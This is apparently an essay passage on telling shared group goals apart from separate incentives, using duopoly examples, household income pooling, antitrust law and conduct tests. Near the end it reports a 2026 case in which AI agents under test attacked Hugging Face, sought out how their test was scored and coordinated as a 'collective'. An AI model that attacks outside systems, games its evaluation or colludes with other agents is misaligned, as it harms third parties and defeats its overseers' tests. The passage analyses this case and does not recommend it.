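In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergy about outcomes that matter for the task. They accept that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to look. They also treat detecting synergy as the first stage of evidence. Later stages include locating it, showing what causes it and learning to control it.

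A group with a clear goal might even get a low score from Riedl's formula. If ten growers follow their cooperative's plan so closely that any one grower's sales reveal next week's total, the formula would count that information once for the group and then subtract it ten times, once for each grower.

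## Which observations would separate a shared goal from separate incentives?

A price cap or a ban on a fee changes what each firm can earn, and usually what the firms can earn together. If prices then move, each firm's own incentives and a shared interest in joint profit may explain the movement equally well. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs a change that should affect how separate firms behave but not how a group with a shared goal behaves, or the reverse. One such change is moving money from one firm to another without altering the total.

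### Does it matter who gets the money?

At the two mineral springs, the water costs nothing to bottle and the price in dollars is 120 − q1 − q2. Suppose that the water authority pays firm 1 a subsidy of $30 for each crate that firm 1 sells, and sends firm 2 the whole bill. The daily profits become

firm 1: q1(120 − q1 − q2) + 30q1

firm 2: q2(120 − q1 − q2) − 30q1.

The subsidy and the bill cancel out, so joint profit at any pair of outputs is the same as before. A family that owned both springs would therefore keep selling 60 crates at $60.

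Separate owners would change their sales in response to the subsidy. The subsidy affects firm 1 like a $30 increase in price, so its best output now satisfies 150 − 2q1 − q2 = 0. Firm 2 can't reduce its bill by changing its own sales, so its condition is still 120 − q1 − 2q2 = 0. Both conditions hold when firm 1 sells 60 crates and firm 2 sells 30. Each sold 40 before the subsidy, so total sales rise from 80 to 90 and the price falls from $40 to $30.

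Coordinating owners are harder to predict. Suppose they have each been selling 30 crates at $60, because each expects that selling more would start a price war in which both return to their Nash outputs. With the subsidy, firm 1 earns $2,700 a day by keeping to 30 crates but $3,600 in the price war, so the threat of a war no longer deters it from selling more. Firm 2 earns $900 a day while firm 1 holds back and loses $900 in the war, so it has a strong reason to offer firm 1 a better deal, such as 45 crates for firm 1 and 15 for itself. The price would still be $60, both owners would do better than in the war, and sustaining the deal would require no more patience than before.

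| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 40 and 40 at $40 | 60 and 30 at $30 |
| Coordinating firms | 30 and 30 at $60 | For example 45 and 15 at $60, or a price war |
| Single owner | 30 and 30 at $60 | 30 and 30 at $60 |

A price that stays at $60 is therefore not enough to show that the owners share a goal. The investigator also has to check whether sales have moved towards firm 1, or whether firm 2 has started paying firm 1 privately.

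The size of the subsidy matters too. If it is $30 a crate, firm 2 loses money when the owners act separately, and it would close if that let it stop paying the subsidy. With a subsidy of $12, separate firms would sell 48 and 36 crates at $36 each, and firm 2 would still earn $720 a day. With a subsidy of $6, patient owners who coordinate could keep selling 30 crates each, and an investigator might mistake them for a family.

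Owners who haven't noticed the transfer will also do nothing. To rule this out, the authority could make another change that a single owner ought to respond to, such as a charge of $30 a crate at both springs. The family would cut its sales from 60 crates to 45 and raise the price to $75. If the owners respond to the charge as the family would but ignore the transfer, joint profit becomes a much better explanation of their behavior. Even then, they might be separate owners who have signed a contract to pool their profits, so the investigator should check for such a contract.

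The test is designed to detect a goal of joint profit, but a group could have a different goal. A growers' cooperative that wanted to keep every member in business, for example, might respond to the transfer by helping the grower who had to pay. Anyone who proposes a collective goal therefore has to specify it before the transfer is made.

Nobody could easily impose such a transfer on a street of cafés, but an experimenter could impose one on pricing programs by adding money to one program's profit for each sale and taking the same amount from the other's. Unlike the damages in Garra's experiment, this would give a single owner of both programs no reason to change either price.

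### Do couples pool their money?

Economists have tested married couples in much the same way. A model that treats a household as one decision-maker implies *income pooling*, which means that what the couple buys depends on their total income, not on which spouse receives it.

*Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) tests whether couples pool their income by studying a change that the couples had not chosen. In the late 1970s, a British reform transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. Lundberg and colleagues found strong evidence in family spending surveys that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing at the same time. Comparing wives who earn a lot with wives who earn little would be a poor test, because a woman who takes an office job brings in more money and also needs office clothes. The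 couple would therefore spend more on her clothes even if they pooled all their income.

The reform is a more likely cause of the shift than a change in fashion. The timing alone doesn't establish this, but later research found no similar shift among married couples without children, who had no child allowance to transfer.

This counts against the idea that the household had one fixed objective, but it doesn't show that husbands and wives ignored each other's wishes. A couple might discuss and agree on every purchase, but give the wife's preferences more weight once more of the money is hers. They would be cooperating, but their shared goal would depend on who gets paid. If even couples who share a home and children act differently depending on who gets the money, we should want good evidence before we believe that rival petrol stations act as though it makes no difference.

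The opposite result, with spending on the children unchanged, would have been harder to interpret, because parents who decide separately how much to give can also produce it. Suppose a father puts $50 a week towards the children's costs and the mother puts in $30. A reform then moves $10 a week from his income to hers. If each now gives $40, the children get as much as before, and each parent has as much left over. Rival firms that pay into a common advertising fund could cancel out a transfer in the same way, because each cares about the total in the fund for its own reasons.

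### Does anyone give up profit for the others?

A member makes an *uncompensated sacrifice* if it gives up some of its own profit to benefit the group, without expecting a reward for doing so or a punishment for refusing.

Suppose water from spring 2 now costs $30 a crate to draw, while water from spring 1 is still free. Separate owners would sell 50 crates a day from spring 1 and 20 from spring 2, at $50 a crate. Firm 1 would earn $2,500 a day and firm 2 would earn $400. A family that owned both springs would close spring 2, sell 60 crates a day from spring 1 at $60 each, and earn $3,600 a day, which is $700 more than the two firms' combined earnings.

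If the owner of spring 2 is a separate profit maximiser, the spring stays open. If the owners are coordinating, the owner of spring 2 might close it in return for at least $400 a day, or because firm 1 has threatened something worse. Firm 1 can afford to pay because it gains $1,100 a day from the closure. We would expect the owner to close the spring without payment or threat only if the owners shared a goal.

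An investigator who finds spring 2 closed would still need to rule out explanations other than a shared goal. Firm 1 might be paying the owner of spring 2 through another company, or might have promised a favour next year. The owner might hold shares in spring 1, want to retire, or have misjudged the cost of drawing water. The sacrifice must also benefit another member of the group. The Gemini pricing agents that stayed at 3.00 gave up profit without helping one another.

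Even a real sacrifice may come from one person's kindness. If the owner of spring 2 closes it out of fondness for the owner of spring 1, the goal belongs to the owner of spring 2 and not to the pair. A better test would be to reverse who loses by closing a few years later and see whether the owner of spring 1 closes in turn.

American courts have long faced a similar problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade but does not prohibit firms from independently doing the same thing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) concerned four regional telephone companies that allegedly controlled at least 90 per cent of local service in the 48 contiguous states. Customers claimed that all four had obstructed new competitors and stayed out of one another's territories. The head of one company had said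 that competing in another's territory could bring in quick money, "but that doesn't make it right".

The trial court found nothing in the complaint to suggest that staying out went against the companies' apparent economic interests, even though that remark sounds like it describes a sacrifice. The court also thought that each company's wish to defend its own territory fully explained why it had obstructed newcomers. An appeals court let the case continue, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a complaint must include enough facts to suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough because it fits independent decisions just as well.

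Lawyers call the additional facts *plus factors*, and an act against a firm's own interest is one. Both sides in the case also accepted that a court could plausibly infer a conspiracy if competitors all made complicated and unprecedented pricing changes at the same moment, for no other discernible reason. A rule change gives them another reason. If every café on a street raises its prices in the week that a surcharge ban begins, the ban explains the timing. Some complaints do meet the standard. In a later case, the Second Circuit (2010), which the Supreme Court had overruled in the earlier one, found enough facts to suggest an agreement and sent the case back to the trial court.

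Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, objects to giving this distinction so much weight. Firms that understand their market well may keep prices high without communicating, and customers then pay as much as they would under a secret deal. He also argues that looking for signs of an agreement can lead to perverse results, because firms have the least need to talk where coordination is easiest. Evidence that a market is ideal for coordination can therefore make an explicit agreement seem less likely. He would prefer the law to focus on whether firms have coordinated on high prices and how much harm they have done.

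His objection also affects what we can learn from acts against self-interest. A petrol station owner who keeps prices up for fear of a price war is protecting their own profit, even if it looks like a sacrifice. Members of a formal cartel also usually stay because leaving would cost them money. So proof that firms made an agreement shows that they coordinated, but each firm may still care only about its own profit.

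### Can price movements reveal how firms compete?

Sacrifices are easier to recognise when we know what a firm's costs are, and outsiders rarely do. Bresnahan (1982), in *The oligopoly solution concept is identified*, showed how an economist could sometimes infer from prices and quantities alone whether firms were competing or pricing like a cartel. He used a number, λ, that measures market power. With straight-line demand,

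price − cost of one more crate = λ × b × Q,

where Q is total sales and b is the number of dollars by which the price falls when the firms sell one more crate. Under perfect competition λ is 0, for a perfect cartel it is 1, and for n separate Cournot firms it is 1/n. At the original springs, where b is 1 and water is free, the separate firms sell 80 crates at $40, so λ is ½. The family sells 60 at $60, so λ is 1.

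If we don't know the cost, one price and quantity can fit any value of λ. The three industries in the table all sell 60 crates at $60, but they differ in how they compete and in what one more crate costs when they already sell Q crates.

| Industry | Cost of one more crate | Price = 120 − Q | Price = 140 − Q | Price = 180 − 2Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | Q dollars | 60 crates at $60 | 70 crates at $70 | 60 crates at $60 |
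| Two separate Cournot firms | Q/2 dollars | 60 crates at $60 | 70 crates at $70 | about 51 crates at $77 |
| Cartel | Nothing | 60 crates at $60 | 70 crates at $70 | 45 crates at $90 |

When buyers will pay $20 more for any given quantity, all three industries respond in the same way, so the response doesn't help us tell them apart. In the last column, demand has rotated around the old price. Buyers would still take 60 crates at $60, but a $10 price rise now reduces sales by only five crates instead of ten. Competitive sellers can't exploit this, so their price stays at $60, while the cartel can and charges $90.

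According to *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2024), changes in demand reveal λ only if they alter both the slope and the height of the demand curve. This condition is less strict than the one economists had relied on since 1982, so λ can also be worked out in some markets that the older condition excluded. Suppose only the slope changes, so that the price is 120 − bQ for different values of b. A cartel with free water and a competitive industry in which every crate costs $60 would both charge $60, whatever the value of b.

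The changes in demand must not affect costs, either. A heatwave could make people less sensitive to the price of water, but it could also dry up some springs and make water more expensive to supply. If the price then rose, we wouldn't know whether the owners were exploiting their customers or only covering the higher cost.

*Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) compared a collusive model of carmakers' pricing with a competitive one, using the same assumptions about demand and costs for both. The collusive model fitted better in 1954 and 1956, and the competitive one in 1955, the year of an apparent price war. Coordination that broke down and then recovered would explain this sequence well, but an explanation based on a shared goal would need a reason for the goal to lapse for a year.

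But the collusive model describes only which prices the firms chose, so coordinating firms that reach the single owner's price should produce the same result as firms that share a goal. Matsumura and Otani recount Kenneth Corts's criticism that when firms keep prices high because they will meet again, the estimate of λ can be wrong even if the firms are earning the largest possible joint profit. One possible reason is that a change in demand also changes how tempting it is to undercut the others. If the firms then have to settle for a lower price, they may look more competitive than they are.

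Newer tests usually compare complete models of how firms behave. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) starts with an estimate of demand and uses each model to work out the firms' *markups*, the difference between price and cost. The test then needs *instruments*, outside changes that affect markups but are unrelated to unobserved changes in cost. Suppose the springs are a cartel with free water, and demand rotates as in the table. The competitive model would then imply that one more crate cost $60 when the springs sold 60 and costs $90 now that they sell 45. Nothing has changed at the springs to explain that increase, which is evidence against the competitive model.

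Whether a model can fail such a test depends on which models we compare it with and which outside changes, or instruments, we use. If a chain charges the same price in hundreds of towns, a new rival in one town will hardly affect that price, so we can learn little from the rival's arrival about how the chain competes. Duarte and colleagues found this kind of weakness when they compared five accounts of how manufacturers and shops set yoghurt prices. With some commonly used instruments, the test had almost no chance of picking out the better account. Stronger instruments supported the account in which manufacturers set the retail price.

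The test also picks the better of two models even when both are wrong. Dearing, Magnolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Firm Conduct*, studied marijuana shops in Washington State from 2014 to 2017. A model in which shops simply charged twice their costs fitted the data better than one in which each shop chose its most profitable price given its rivals' prices. An economist who compared only separate profit maximisers with a cartel would have had to choose one of them, even though the shops might not have been maximising anything.

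Dearing and colleagues explain that which outside changes are useful for telling models apart depends on how strongly each model predicts that firms will pass on costs. Under a doubling rule or a trebling rule, a shop's price doesn't depend on its rivals' costs, so changes in those costs could never separate the two rules, but changes in a tax on the shop could. *Pass-through*, the amount by which a price rises when a cost does, is also how we measure how much of a banned fee comes back, so data from a rule change may be suitable for a test of conduct if the rule affects some firms more than others.

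*An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework* (Hong, Kim and Kim, 2025) proposes a simpler method that compares how well two price regressions fit the data, without first estimating demand and supply in full. In simulations, it detected collusion about as well as existing methods or better. It would make a first check easier for a regulator, but either coordination or a shared goal could still explain a positive result.

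### What if the members change?

Separate incentives can preserve an outcome even after every member of a group is replaced, so its survival doesn't show that the group has a goal of its own. Suppose both spring owners retire and sell to strangers who know the demand for water and care only about their own profits. The strangers will soon be selling 40 crates each, as the old owners did, because there are still two springs, free water and the same customers.

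A cooperative can keep its target after new growers replace the old ones, because the board still has the plan. The target's survival therefore fits a shared goal, but a structural cause explains it just as well. If anything, it is evidence against a goal that existed only in the old members' minds, since that goal should have left with them. Critch's robust processes also survive a change of agents, and he explained them by competitive pressure.

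How the members were replaced can help separate the two explanations. When one grower leaves at a time, those who remain can teach each newcomer what the group is trying to do. If everyone leaves at once, nobody is left to teach the newcomers, so an outcome that then returns to its old level probably comes from the market's costs and customers, or from something the old members left behind, such as a written plan. The investigator can take the plan away and see whether the outcome still returns.

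Coordination should be more fragile when a member is replaced, at least for a while. A new petrol station owner doesn't know how the owner across the road will respond to a price cut, and may try one to find out. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn gave trained pricing programs unfamiliar partners, most of the extra profit from high prices disappeared, even though costs and customers were unchanged. Market structure alone therefore couldn't have kept prices high. The result also counts against the idea that each program carried a goal with it, because such a goal should have helped it cooperate with any partner that had the same one.

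Moving the members to a new market would test the other half of the explanation. Suppose the two former spring owners buy the only two bakeries in a distant town. If they earn the largest joint profit there too, even when neither can detect a secret price cut by the other, they probably brought a common aim with them. But they might instead have brought a private agreement, or just a habit of charging high prices.

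If a company shuts down an AI pricing agent and starts a new copy of the same model with the same instructions, the new agent will probably behave much like the old one, so the company will have replaced a member of the group in name only. To learn something from the replacement, the company would have to use a different model or different instructions.

### What can messages and plans add?

An investigator can learn from prices what firms did, and from messages what they meant to do if things had gone differently. If the board of a growers' cooperative writes in March that it will switch to export markets if the government closes the local one, and makes the switch in June after the closure, the investigator doesn't have to infer the aim from the switch. The plan existed before the obstacle, as Mayr thought a goal-directed process required.

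A message can also show that firms are coordinating without sharing a goal. "If you cut your price, I'll cut mine" is a threat between owners who each want to protect their own profits. A trade association may make prices rise together by telling every café in its newsletter what card payments cost, without asking anyone to do anything. More useful evidence would be a request that one member accept a loss for the others, together with records of what that member did next and whether anyone paid or threatened it.

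People and programs can also write things that have little to do with how they act. The Gemini agents called a price cooperative when it was costing all of them money. Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes and checked whether its price changed, so they didn't have to rely on what it wrote. An experimenter could similarly change a whole group's shared plan without changing what any member stands to gain. Separate profit maximisers would ignore the new plan unless it contained useful information. Coordinating members would follow it as long as they expected to lose by leaving it, and members with a shared goal might follow it even when leaving would be more profitable.

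Many agents can also have identical instructions without having one goal between them. A hundred runners told to win a race each want a different result, because each wants to be the winner. A hundred volunteers told to find a lost child all want the same result, but we could still describe them as a hundred separate people who each want the child found. If an experimenter privately told one member of each group that their own part was finished, the runner would stop, but the volunteer would keep searching until somebody found the child. The search party would have a goal that isn't just a summary of the volunteers' goals only if something else guided it, such as a coordinator's plan that volunteers followed even when they would have chosen to search elsewhere.

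In a July 2026 case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how their test's scoring worked, and that agents recruited others to end their own runs and gather information for the "collective".

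An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have had a reason to seek that information, so many agents could have joined because each had a copy of the same goal. Ending a run for the others looks more like a sacrifice with nothing in return, though an agent that already expected to fail would have given up very little by stopping. It might also have been following a habit of helping that it shared with other copies of the same model. To tell whether stopping was a sacrifice, an investigator would need to know how well each agent that stopped had expected to do if it carried on.

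### How do the three explanations compare?

In this table, the shared goal is joint profit, and the members know about each change and have had time to respond.

| Observation | Separate incentives | Coordination | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money moves from one member to another and the total stays the same | Outputs and prices change | The price may hold, but a large transfer shifts sales or private payments towards the member that gains | Nothing changes |
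| A member could give up profit to help the others | It refuses | It agrees in return for a reward or to avoid a punishment | It may agree with neither |
| Demand rotates around the current price | The price moves less than a cartel's, or not at all under perfect competition | The price moves like a cartel's unless undercutting becomes too tempting | The price moves like a cartel's |
| New members replace all the old ones at once | The outcome returns once the newcomers know the market | The outcome may lapse until the newcomers learn how the others respond | The outcome lapses unless a plan or procedure passes the goal on |
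| The same members move to a new market | Each does what pays best there | They coordinate again only if they can detect and punish cheating | They pursue joint profit there too |
| The group's plan changes but nobody's payoffs do | Members ignore it unless it contains useful information | Members follow it if leaving would cost them | Members may follow it even at a cost to themselves |
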